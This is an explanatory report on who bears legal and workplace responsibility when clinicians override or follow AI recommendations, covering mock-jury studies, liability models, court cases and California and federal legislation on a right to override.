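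Giving the standard dose added 0.29 points, also regardless of what the AI had recommended. A doctor who rejects advice to give standard care therefore loses 0.42 points for disagreeing and another 0.29 for not giving standard care, a total of 0.71. A doctor who rejects unusual advice loses the same 0.42 but gains 0.29 for giving standard care. The two effects almost cancel out, leaving a near-neutral net loss of 0.13. If real jurors think like these participants, Price and colleagues were right that standard care helps but wrong to expect it to be enough on its own.

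The German physicians responded differently. They rated the standard dose only 0.24 points lower when the AI had advised against it, a difference that may be due to chance. They rated the nonstandard dose about 0.76 points lower when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice. In a court that relies on such experts, standard care may protect a doctor much as Price and colleagues predicted, and a doctor who departs from it would be safer with the AI's support.

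Tobia and colleagues expected the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common, because people tend to consider common behaviour reasonable. But in the United States, going against the AI lowered ratings of the doctor's decision by 1.22 points in 2020 and by only 0.42 in 2023. The two studies used different recruitment companies and excluded many participants who failed their checks (about a third in the first study and nearly half of the Americans in the second), so attitudes may have changed less than these figures suggest. Participants also tended to find the doctor's decision reasonable even when it went against the AI, with most average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so a lower rating would not necessarily lead to a verdict against the doctor.

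### Verdicts on a missed diagnosis

In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues had 652 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the members of each group to one of five versions of the story, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted "no" as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results.

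| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. For the brain bleed, participants were 46% more likely to side with the patient when the AI had flagged it than when the AI had also missed it (72.9% against 50.0%). For the cancer, they were 24% more likely. An AI that agreed with the radiologist did not clearly help the defence compared with no AI, but one that disagreed clearly hurt it. Patients in the lung-screening experiment reacted very similarly, trusting a radiologist no more when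 the AI agreed.

### Whether the extra blame is a mistake

Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people treat AI as "magic" and assume it gets everything right. If so, the extra blame comes partly from a misunderstanding, and information about the AI's errors should reduce it. In the brain bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%.

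Some extra blame would be fair, though, because a flag is a reason to look again. A flag that is right half the time is a strong warning, since only a small share of all head scans show a bleed. Yet participants who knew that half the flags were wrong judged the radiologist no more harshly than those who read about no AI. They may have taken "50% wrong" to mean that the flag was no more informative than a coin toss.

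A 50% error rate can also make the radiologist's decision look worse than it was. Suppose the software flags 100 scans, of which 50 show a bleed. The radiologist recognises 48 of the bleeds and rejects the other 52 flags. Only 2 of those 52 are right, or about 4%, which is similar to the share in Moscow. A jury assessing how much warning the radiologist had needs the 4% figure, because the error rate for all flags includes many obvious bleeds that nobody disputed.

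Disclosing error rates also helps a radiologist who agreed with the AI. When participants knew that only 1% of the system's all-clears were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the bleed case fell from 50% to 34%. They may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such an accurate system missed it. With error rates disclosed, participants were still 44% more likely to side with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed than when it had missed it (48.8% against 34.0%), almost the same relative difference as without disclosure. For the cancer, the relative difference was 30% with disclosure and 24% without. Each version had only about 130 participants, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that disclosure makes jurors more lenient toward radiologists without removing the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

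### Reading the scan twice

In a further experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same researchers changed how the radiologist had worked with the AI. In the story, which AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes in more detail, a 50-year-old had signs of a stroke. The treating doctor ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding. The AI flagged a bleed, the radiologist reported none, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

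In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag. Of the 142 participants given the first version, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) given the second. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier study's version without AI, so the second reading removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

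The result suggests that jurors care about how a radiologist reached a decision, which they are also supposed to consider under negligence law. It isn't clear which part of the process mattered to them. They may have given the radiologist credit for spending more time on the scan, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. Hospitals would adopt different routines depending on the explanation. If time is what matters, two readings with the AI's output on screen might protect the radiologist equally well.

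Reading every scan twice takes radiologists more time, and Bernstein says in an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that each practice has to weigh that time against its legal risk. The experiment doesn't show whether the second reading would have helped the patient, because in the story the radiologist misses the bleed both times.

### The incentive to order another test

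If a radiologist reads 1,000 scans as normal and each has a 2% chance of showing a bleed, the radiologist will miss about 20 bleeds. If all 20 patients sued and jurors reacted as in the 2025 experiment, they would blame the radiologist for about 10 of the misses if the AI had cleared the scans, and for nearly 15 if it had flagged them. The radiologist is therefore 46% more likely to be blamed for a missed bleed when the AI flagged the scan, even though the number of misses is the same.

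This can change which patients get further tests. Suppose the radiologist considers losing a lawsuit 200 times as bad as the trouble of recommending another scan, and thinks only about these personal costs. If the AI has cleared the patient, recommending another scan becomes worthwhile when the chance of a bleed exceeds

1 / (200 × 0.50) = 1%.

If the AI has flagged a bleed, the threshold is

1 / (200 × 0.729) ≈ 0.69%.

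If the radiologist estimates a patient's risk at 0.8% after considering the AI's output, the patient would therefore get another scan only if the AI had flagged the case.

Doctors who order tests mainly to avoid lawsuits are practising defensive medicine. This can still be worthwhile. Scanning 1,000 patients who each have a 0.8% chance of a bleed would find about 8 bleeds and involve about 992 needless scans, which is justified if a missed bleed is more than 124 times as bad as a needless scan. But the risk of a lawsuit sets the radiologist's threshold, whether or not the extra scans are good for patients.

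Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, argues that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests as a result. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists said that fear of lawsuits affected them. These studies did not measure whether that fear leads radiologists to order more tests after an AI flag, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

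In the stroke case, following the AI's warning could also do serious harm. If the radiologist reported a bleed that wasn't there, the patient might not get a drug that could have prevented lasting disability. This patient could sue too, but would have to show that the drug would have helped, and the radiologist could point to the AI's flag. None of the mock jurors judged a case of this kind, so the experiments don't measure the blame for wrongly following a warning.

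### Whether to use AI at all

If a flag makes a missed bleed harder to defend, a doctor might prefer not to have the AI's output. A rough calculation with the Stockholm figures suggests when this would make sense. Radiologists working without AI missed 24 bleeds, 17 of which the best system flagged. If all 24 patients had sued and juries had found against the radiologists at the mock jurors' rate of 56.3%, the radiologists would have lost about 13.5 cases.

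Suppose the radiologists had used the system and dismissed all 17 correct flags. The expected number of findings against them would rise to about 15.9, with 3.5 for the bleeds that the system also missed and 12.4 for those it flagged. But each correct flag they accepted would prevent a missed bleed and the resulting lawsuit. Accepting at least 4 of the 17 would bring the total below the 13.5 expected without the system. On these figures, leaving aside any lawsuits over false alarms, the AI raises radiologists' legal risk only if they dismiss at least 14 of the 17 correct flags.

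Dai and Singh reach a less reassuring conclusion in a model of doctors who choose treatments. The doctor in the model cares about the patient, earns a fee for using AI, and faces more liability for harm if the treatment went against the AI's advice. In easy cases, where the doctor is already confident, the AI will probably agree, so the doctor may use it for the fee and ignore the output. In harder cases, the AI is more likely to contradict the doctor, so the doctor may avoid using it even though it could have improved the decision.

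In this model, a more accurate AI can make doctors more reluctant to use it for some patients, because a doctor who intends to ignore its advice faces more liability. Making the AI's advice the legal standard of care would lead doctors to use the AI more appropriately for some patients and less appropriately for others. Dai and Singh also consider an insurer that pays for the AI only when the doctor follows it, which reduces needless use but adds a financial cost to every override.

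In the United States, a 2024 federal rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a doctor's use of a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. In the model, a doctor who follows the tool's wrong advice for one of these patients may be liable. The model leaves out malpractice, so it doesn't cover the penalty that mock jurors impose for overriding AI advice.

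In the model, a doctor choosing between two treatments consults the AI only when unsure which is right. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the AI is right 90% of the time for patients in the disadvantaged group, and consulting it has a net cost of 0.05. Without liability, the doctor consults it whenever the first treatment has between a 15% and an 85% chance of being right. If the doctor gives liability for following wrong advice as much weight as the value of the right treatment, the range shrinks to 25–75%. All probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common in the model, so the doctor goes from using the AI for 70% of these patients to using it for 50%.

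The company that makes the AI loses income when doctors stop using it, which gives it a reason to improve the tool. In this example, raising the tool's accuracy for the disadvantaged group from 90% to 95% would bring use back to 70%. Luan and colleagues find that as liability increases, use for these patients first falls, then rises once the company finds the improvement worth paying for. A little liability may therefore be worse for these patients than none or a lot.

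Malpractice liability for overriding might not lead to the same improvements. A company has less reason to reduce false alarms if doctors follow them out of fear, unless the hospitals that buy the system object to the extra tests.

### From mock jurors to real trials

The mock jurors read a short description and answered alone, while real jurors hear evidence from both sides. The American Medical Association's *Top court* reports that Kentucky's highest court upheld the state's practice of requiring expert evidence in malpractice cases. A radiologist testifying for the defence could explain how faint the bleed was and how often the software raises false alarms, and an expert for the patient could point to the spot the software had marked. Tobia and colleagues note that nobody knows whether jurors tend to favour the experts who support taking the AI's advice.

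Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the penalty larger. If twelve jurors first vote independently and each has a 50% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will do so in about 39% of juries, compared with about 92% if each has a 72.9% chance. If the verdict then follows the initial majority, a 23-point gap between individual jurors becomes a gap of more than 50 points between verdicts. Shared evidence could weaken this effect, because a persuasive expert may sway all twelve jurors in the same direction.

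Everyone in these experiments also knew that the patient had been harmed. A doctor deciding whether to follow the AI doesn't know that yet, and has to consider how likely harm is as well as who would be blamed. Tobia and colleagues describe a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI's advice, though standard, would hurt the patient. Jurors would probably be more forgiving if the doctor followed the advice, but rejecting it could still be legally safer because an unharmed patient has little to sue over.

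Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments are still relevant to them because lawyers negotiate based on what a jury would probably do. A flag on file might also make a patient more likely to sue or a lawyer more willing to take the case, and the 46% figure does not include any such effect.

### What courts have decided

Court decisions provide little evidence about how overriding or following an AI recommendation affects liability. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes the case law on physical injuries caused by AI or other software as sparse. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 relevant decisions, including some from outside healthcare. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts still saw few established precedents in November 2026. There appears to be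 no published judgment on whether a doctor was negligent for overriding an AI's recommendation.

Berz argues that under English law a doctor would not be obliged to follow an AI solely because it was more accurate. A court would first have to find that the tool was suitable for the patient, that a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, and that the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave its advice. Even then, overriding the tool would not automatically be negligent, but the doctor would need a reasoned explanation. If doctors came to rely on a tool routinely, those who departed from it would have to cite something about the patient or a known weakness of the tool.

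Berz argues that following an endorsed tool would ordinarily be reasonable, but would not protect a doctor in every case. In Berz's example, a patient has a brain tumour, but the AI finds no sign of it and the doctor stops investigating. The doctor might be negligent if the tool had never been validated on patients of that kind, or if its own highlighted image contradicted its conclusion. English judges who took this approach would probably treat disagreement more neutrally than the mock jurors did, because a doctor would need good reasons either to override the tool or to follow it.

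In *Burns v. Sobieraj*, a case that did not involve AI, a jury cleared a doctor accused of failing to recognise a possible cancer on lung X-rays. Daily Record's *Fourth Department* (2026) reports that a New York appeals court reversed the result because the jury had been given an "error in judgment" instruction. This instruction tells jurors that a doctor is not negligent merely because a reasonable judgment turned out badly, and New York courts reserve it for doctors who chose between medically acceptable options. A radiologist who examined an AI's flag and rejected it made a choice, unlike one who never noticed the bleed, so future courts may have to decide whether accepting and rejecting the flag were both medically acceptable.

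*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a software case from Alabama, concerned a program for preventing heart disease. According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court relied on the software's licence, which left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans.

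## Who bears the loss and who can be punished at work

A negligence verdict settles whether a doctor was at fault, but someone else usually pays the damages. An employer can punish a doctor or nurse for disagreeing with an AI system even if there is no verdict and no patient was harmed.

### One missed bleed, two decisions

Suppose a patient's head scan shows a bleed. In one case, the AI system flags it and the radiologist overrides the system. In the other, the system clears the scan, and the radiologist suspects a bleed but defers. Either way, the patient goes home and suffers brain damage. Care and lost earnings come to $600,000, and a jury would add $400,000 for pain and disability.

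The patient bears the loss first, along with the patient's health insurer, which pays for part of the extra treatment, and often nobody else ever bears any of it. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, a study of New York hospitals, Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim.

If the patient sues and the radiologist is a hospital employee, the hospital is liable for the radiologist's negligence. A malpractice insurer normally pays the lawyers and the damages, up to the limit of the policy. The patient's health insurer may be able to reclaim its costs from the award. If the radiologist belongs to an independent group, the group's insurer pays, and the hospital may argue that it owes nothing.

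Because insurance usually covers damages, radiologists seldom pay them out of their own pockets. In the United States, however, insurers must report any malpractice payment they make for an individual practitioner to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there.

The two versions differ most for the developer. After the harmful override, the developer faces little risk of liability because its system was right. The patient might argue that the system had raised so many false alarms that nobody trusted it anymore, but that case is hard to make.

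After the harmful deference, the patient can also try to sue the developer, because the system was wrong. This is harder than suing a doctor because the patient needs experts who can show how the software failed, and some courts have doubted that software counts as a product under product liability law. The developer can also argue that the radiologist was supposed to catch the error. Licence wording to that effect protected the developer in the Alabama heart-software case, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

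### What the vendor's contract changes

Hospitals and developers can also agree in advance who will bear a loss, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose the jury in the deference case assigns 50% of the fault to the radiologist, 20% to the hospital for never testing the system on its own patients, and 30% to the developer. The hospital employs the radiologist, so it is liable for both their shares, or 70%.

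| What happened | Hospital and its insurer pay | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful override | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Harmful deference, no indemnity | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Harmful deference, hospital indemnifies developer | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Harmful deference, developer indemnifies hospital | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, but capped at $100,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |

A hospital that indemnifies the developer pays as much when a clinician causes harm by following the software as when a clinician causes harm by overriding it, even though the software is partly at fault in the first case. An indemnity from the developer is worth little to the hospital if the contract caps it at, say, one year's licence fee. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms before they buy the software. A large hospital chain can do so, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's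 standard contract.

Neither the patient nor the radiologist has signed the licence, and the patient can still sue either company that did. The licence can therefore give "the clinician" final responsibility for every output without any clinician having agreed to it, and the developer can later cite that clause in court.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the person nearest to a failure, even when that person had limited control over it. She compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

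One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling. Elish argues that the public explanation for the accident became operator error, although the design of the control panel had misled the operators.

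Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to British medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*. They argue that when a system makes a recommendation and a clinician makes the final decision, the clinician is likely to absorb the liability for the system's errors, as a heat sink absorbs heat. The clinician had no part in designing the system and often cannot see how it reached its output, but a patient will find it easier to prove that the clinician made a poor decision than that the software was defective.

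*Calibrating AI Reliance*, a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum by Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers, describes a "superhuman dilemma" for doctors. They must rely on AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, usually without being told which it is, and they can expect blame for both kinds of error. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to share the work of telling good outputs from bad ones, through checklists, training and feedback on past decisions.

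These arguments rest on accident histories and legal reasoning, and there are too few court decisions to count who has paid for AI errors. The mock-jury experiments do not show how jurors would divide blame, because jurors decided only whether the radiologist was at fault and could not blame the hospital or the developer.

A person in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and brought no criminal case against the company. Federal investigators faulted Uber's weak safety culture, which fits Elish's account, but they also found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip.

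### Whether the person with final authority should answer for it

Hospitals, developers and many patients would reply that somebody has to be answerable, and that it should naturally be the person who makes the final decision. The radiologist is the only person who looks at this patient's scan. If radiologists could blame the software for every error, they would have less reason to look carefully, and the patient might find that nobody accepted responsibility.

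The argument for holding professionals responsible is persuasive when they could have caught the error by taking reasonable care. A radiologist who has the images open, ten minutes to spare and no pressure to agree with the AI should be held responsible for dismissing a correct flag without reading it. But professionals who formally have the final say sometimes have little ability to exercise it in practice.

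A professional may not have enough time to check each AI recommendation. Suppose a nurse receives 60 alerts in a twelve-hour shift, and checking one properly takes four minutes. Checking all of them would take four hours, a third of the shift, on top of the nurse's other work. If the hospital's staffing allows one hour for alerts, the nurse can check 15 and must accept or dismiss the other 45 without a proper check. Some of those 45 decisions will be wrong however careful the nurse is, and only the hospital can change the staffing or the number of alerts.

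The system may also lack information. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. According to Bettelheim, the doctor may have no way to check what information the system was given.

The professional may also lack real freedom to refuse, because the employer requires agreement or punishes disagreement. The argument from final authority is then much weaker, since the employer has in effect made the decision.

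Economists of law often ask who could have prevented a harm most cheaply, a test associated with Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a software fault causes missed bleeds at 200 hospitals. The developer could fix it for $2 million, or each hospital could pay its radiologists $100,000 a year to recheck every scan the system clears, for a total of $20 million a year. If the radiologists bear all the blame, the developer has little reason to make the cheaper fix. But if the harm occurred because a radiologist never opened the images, the radiologist could have prevented it at a lower cost than any change to the software.

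Under the test, each party is responsible for what it controls. The professional would answer for how they used the output, the hospital for staffing and the choice of tool, and the developer for the tool's faults and for disclosing its limits. One harmful decision can involve failures by all three, so several parties may share the loss.

### The AMA's framework and its call for protection

The AMA now argues for a division of this kind. Its framework, which Muoio (2026) dates to October 29 in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, sets out which parties should answer for decisions and failures involving clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, writes that it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to serve as the safeguard against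 patient harm from AI when they do not control much of the system's development and deployment.

Two weeks later the AMA went further. Bettelheim reports that it wants federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA says that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for any harmful errors the product causes.

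Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor how their systems perform, but AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties that don't depend on how risky a product is. Each group wants others to bear more of the burden, as does the AMA, because patients now sue its members.

The AMA's proposal could also make disagreement riskier for doctors than it is now, depending on what "used as intended" means. If the phrase covers only doctors who follow the output, the proposal would protect a doctor who wrongly defers to the AI but not one who wrongly overrides it.

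The earlier decision model, with its 20% threshold for ordering a test, shows how this could harm patients. Suppose a liability shield cuts the doctor's own loss from a missed danger from 4 to 1, the same as the loss from needless caution, but only when the system recommended sending the patient home. The doctor's threshold then becomes 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so a doctor who still thinks the patient has a 40% chance of a bleed would follow the system. The patient's expected loss would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.60, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 if the doctor ordered the test.

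A law could avoid this by protecting any doctor who considered the output with reasonable care, whether or not the doctor then followed it. Injured patients would then have to rely on suing the developer. The AMA's demand for compulsory insurance matters because a patient could otherwise win a case against a start-up that has no money to pay.

### Discipline at work

Employers can discipline workers without waiting for a lawsuit. A hospital can warn, suspend or fire a nurse, write a poor performance review or assign worse shifts. It can restrict a doctor's right to treat patients there, and it may report either of them to a licensing board. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Many nurses have more protection under union contracts that require a good reason for discipline.

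Like the flat cost in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, discipline can follow even an override that did no harm. The best-known allegations of this kind concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used it for patients in private Medicare plans. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the company had set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted, and had tightened this to 1% in 2023. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to the report.

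Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, and the target applies to the total. The predictions add up to 340 days, so a 1% margin is 3.4 days. Letting one patient stay four days longer would miss the target unless the case manager shortened another patient's stay. Although the case manager could disagree with any of the predictions, they could hardly act on more than one disagreement.

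UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In the same month, the families of two patients who had died sued the company in federal court in Minnesota, in a case known as *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care that patients were owed. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because that share of appealed denials was reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. With so few appeals, the reversal rate is weak evidence of the tool's overall error rate. If 1,000 patients had been denied care and 0.2% appealed, the reversal rate would be based on only two patients, who probably had unusually strong cases.

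In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, partly because the plan documents had promised decisions by clinical staff. He allowed the families to gather evidence but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

If the allegations are right, patients and their families bore the loss when case managers followed a harmful recommendation, because they had to pay the bills or go without care. Case managers risked punishment at work if they overrode a recommendation, and the insurer saved money whenever a stay ended early. Nobody who could change the target had a financial reason to do so until the lawsuit.

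Hospital nurses describe similar pressure. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) reports the account of an experienced cancer nurse in California. A system warned that one of the nurse's patients might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse thought the warning was false because the patient had leukaemia, which can also produce an abnormal white blood cell count. Hospital rules called for a blood test. By the nurse's account, overriding the alert required a doctor's approval, and a nurse who turned out to be wrong could face discipline. The nurse drew the blood, although this exposed the patient to some risk of infection and an extra charge.

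The rule has a reasonable purpose, since sepsis can kill within hours and a blood test is usually a small burden. A hospital could defend the rule even if most alerts were false. But it moves the decision from the nurse to the hospital, which should then answer for the burden needless tests place on patients.

Unions have based a campaign on such accounts. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that corporations "want machines to overrule us" and want nurses "to stay quiet about it". Nobody seems to have counted how often hospitals punish nurses for overriding AI recommendations, and neither a union's description of its opponents nor a single nurse's story shows how common it is.

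### What California's AB 2575 would have done

In 2026 the California Nurses Association and the state labour federation sponsored a bill, AB 2575, to protect health workers who disagree with AI. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces, had two main parts, on discipline and liability.

The first part covered workers who used professional judgment in direct patient care. It barred employers from retaliating against them "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," a system's output. It protected both a nurse who followed a wrong alert and one who rejected it. An employer could still judge the decision itself, because workers still had to meet the standard of care and follow the employer's written policies. This comes close to requiring employers to treat disagreement with the software neutrally, since they could discipline a worker for poor care but not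 solely for departing from the system's output.

The bill also addressed a way around the rule. A hospital might otherwise have required nurses to accept every sepsis alert, then dismissed a nurse for breaking that policy. Under AB 2575, a policy that required workers to defer to a system, or not to override it, would not have counted as one of the duties they had to obey.

The word "solely" left a larger gap, because employers can often find a second reason for a dismissal. Suppose a hospital dismissed a nurse who had overridden three alerts and had also arrived late twice. If the hospital could show that the lateness played some part, the override was not the only reason, and the nurse might have lost the case.

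The liability part of AB 2575 concerned the argument that had helped the developer in Alabama. It barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical AI system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause, the legal term for a later event that cuts off an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. National Nurses United described this as a ban on scapegoating the worker.

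The bill would have done less than that word suggests, because defendants could still have presented evidence about how the fault should be shared. In the harmful deference case, the developer could still have persuaded the jury that the radiologist was 95% to blame and the developer only 5%. The bill would only have stopped the developer from arguing that the radiologist's failure reduced its own liability to nothing.

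Whether a developer bears 5% of the fault or none can still make a large difference to a patient. In California, a defendant owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, but the patient can collect all of the economic loss from any defendant at fault. A developer with 5% of the fault would owe $20,000 of the $400,000 for pain and disability. If the radiologist's insurance ran out, the developer might also have to pay up to the full $600,000 for care and lost earnings, and then try to recover the excess from the radiologist.

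The ban would have mattered to hospitals mainly when the worker was not an employee. A hospital gains nothing by blaming its own nurse, since it is liable for the nurse's negligence anyway. But California stops most hospitals from employing doctors directly, so a hospital that chose a faulty system might well want to argue that an independent doctor should have overridden it.

### The hospitals' objections

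A coalition of hospitals, doctors' groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill in an August 18 letter, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026). The coalition argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override AI without supervision. It said hospitals would risk liability if they corrected a worker's mistake through peer review or discipline, and that some hospitals might stop using helpful systems. It also objected to the cost of the disclosure rules, which it said would fall most heavily on clinics that serve the poor.

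Legislators amended the bill three more times after that letter. An earlier version, dated June 18 (LegiScan, *Health care services*, 2026), required hospitals to give staff information about each system on request and protected fewer of the employer's ordinary powers. The final text dropped the disclosure rules and added the duty to follow written policies.

The amendments addressed much, but not all, of the objection about supervision. AB 2575 would have barred adverse action against a worker only if the override was the sole reason for it. The California Hospital Association's statement on its bill tracker that the bill would have barred such action "even when a patient is harmed" is true only in that case. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed an alert without examining the patient. But it might have had to defend the discipline in a state investigation, and the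 state's Labor Commissioner could have ordered temporary relief for the nurse in the meantime. A cautious manager might have let some real errors pass to avoid that process.

A committee had also discussed in April whether the retaliation clause went too far and put all professional accountability on the employer, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The analysis lists the California Medical Association and the state's radiologists and pathologists among the bill's opponents at that stage, although the bill would have protected their members from retaliation. They may have opposed it because many doctors own practices and would themselves have been the employers and the deployers of AI. The new limit on defences in the final text did not cover malpractice suits against licensed people who provide direct care.

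The bill passed the legislature only after failing a first Senate vote. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows that it received 18 votes to 10 on August 28, short of the 21 it needed. The Senate agreed to reconsider and passed an amended version three days later.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on the same day he signed other bills that unions wanted, including limits on using AI to dismiss workers. Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for, and both vetoed bills concerned health workers.

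Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, summarises Governor Newsom's message. He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The message did not mention the limit on developers' and hospitals' defences, so his view of it is unknown.

The final text was meant to address this objection. It left courts and licensing boards to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and required the commissioner to decide only why the employer had acted.

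In a real dispute, the two questions would be hard to separate. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse who overrode a sepsis alert for a patient who then became seriously ill. The hospital says it dismissed the nurse for poor care, but the nurse says it was for the override. The hospital's explanation is believable if any competent nurse would have tested for sepsis, but it looks like an excuse if most would have done what this nurse did. An official without medical training would struggle to tell which is true.

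The official could instead ask how the hospital treated a nurse who missed sepsis when the system also missed it. If that nurse received only a warning for equally poor care, the override probably explains the harsher punishment in the disputed case. This comparison applies the test of neutrality to an employer, and it depends more on personnel files than on medical knowledge. But the hospital may have no comparable case, and even if it does, someone has to judge whether the care was equally poor. The difficulty Newsom raised is therefore real, though an independent clinical adviser might have reduced it.

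### What AB 1979 does instead

Newsom did sign AB 1979, another bill that the nurses' association had sponsored. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires health facilities and medical practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when an AI system informs their care. Facilities may not use AI on its own to perform a clinical task that requires a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in such a task. Like most California laws signed in the autumn, it should take effect on January 1.

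The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians. A licensing board can also seek a court order if a facility's use of AI amounts to practising without a licence. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records a neutral position on the bill as it stood in July.

AB 1979 preserves the ability to disagree with an AI recommendation but changes little about the consequences of doing so. A hospital that stopped nurses from using the override button would probably break the law. A hospital that let nurses use it and then gave them worse shifts for doing so might also have failed to take reasonable steps, but the new rules have no provision on retaliation and no complaint procedure for the nurse. A separate California law forbids health facilities from punishing staff who complain about unsafe care, so a nurse who reports a faulty system has more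 protection than one who overrides it without reporting it.

### The federal Right to Override bill

The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill published by Senator Edward Markey's office, would go further on discipline than either California measure. It would require employers to let health professionals override an AI output whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient. Employers would have to train staff in when and how to override. Each employer would also need an AI committee that met at least quarterly and had no more managers than other staff.

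The bill would forbid punishments such as demotion, a bad performance review, a heavier schedule and the loss of a chance to work from home. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for repeated ones. Professionals could also sue for back pay, temporary reinstatement or up to triple damages.

| | AB 2575 (vetoed) | AB 1979 (signed) | Right to Override bill |
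|---|---|---|---|
| Bars punishment for overriding | Yes, if it is the only reason | Not expressly | Yes |
| Bars punishment for following | Yes, if it is the only reason | Not expressly | No |
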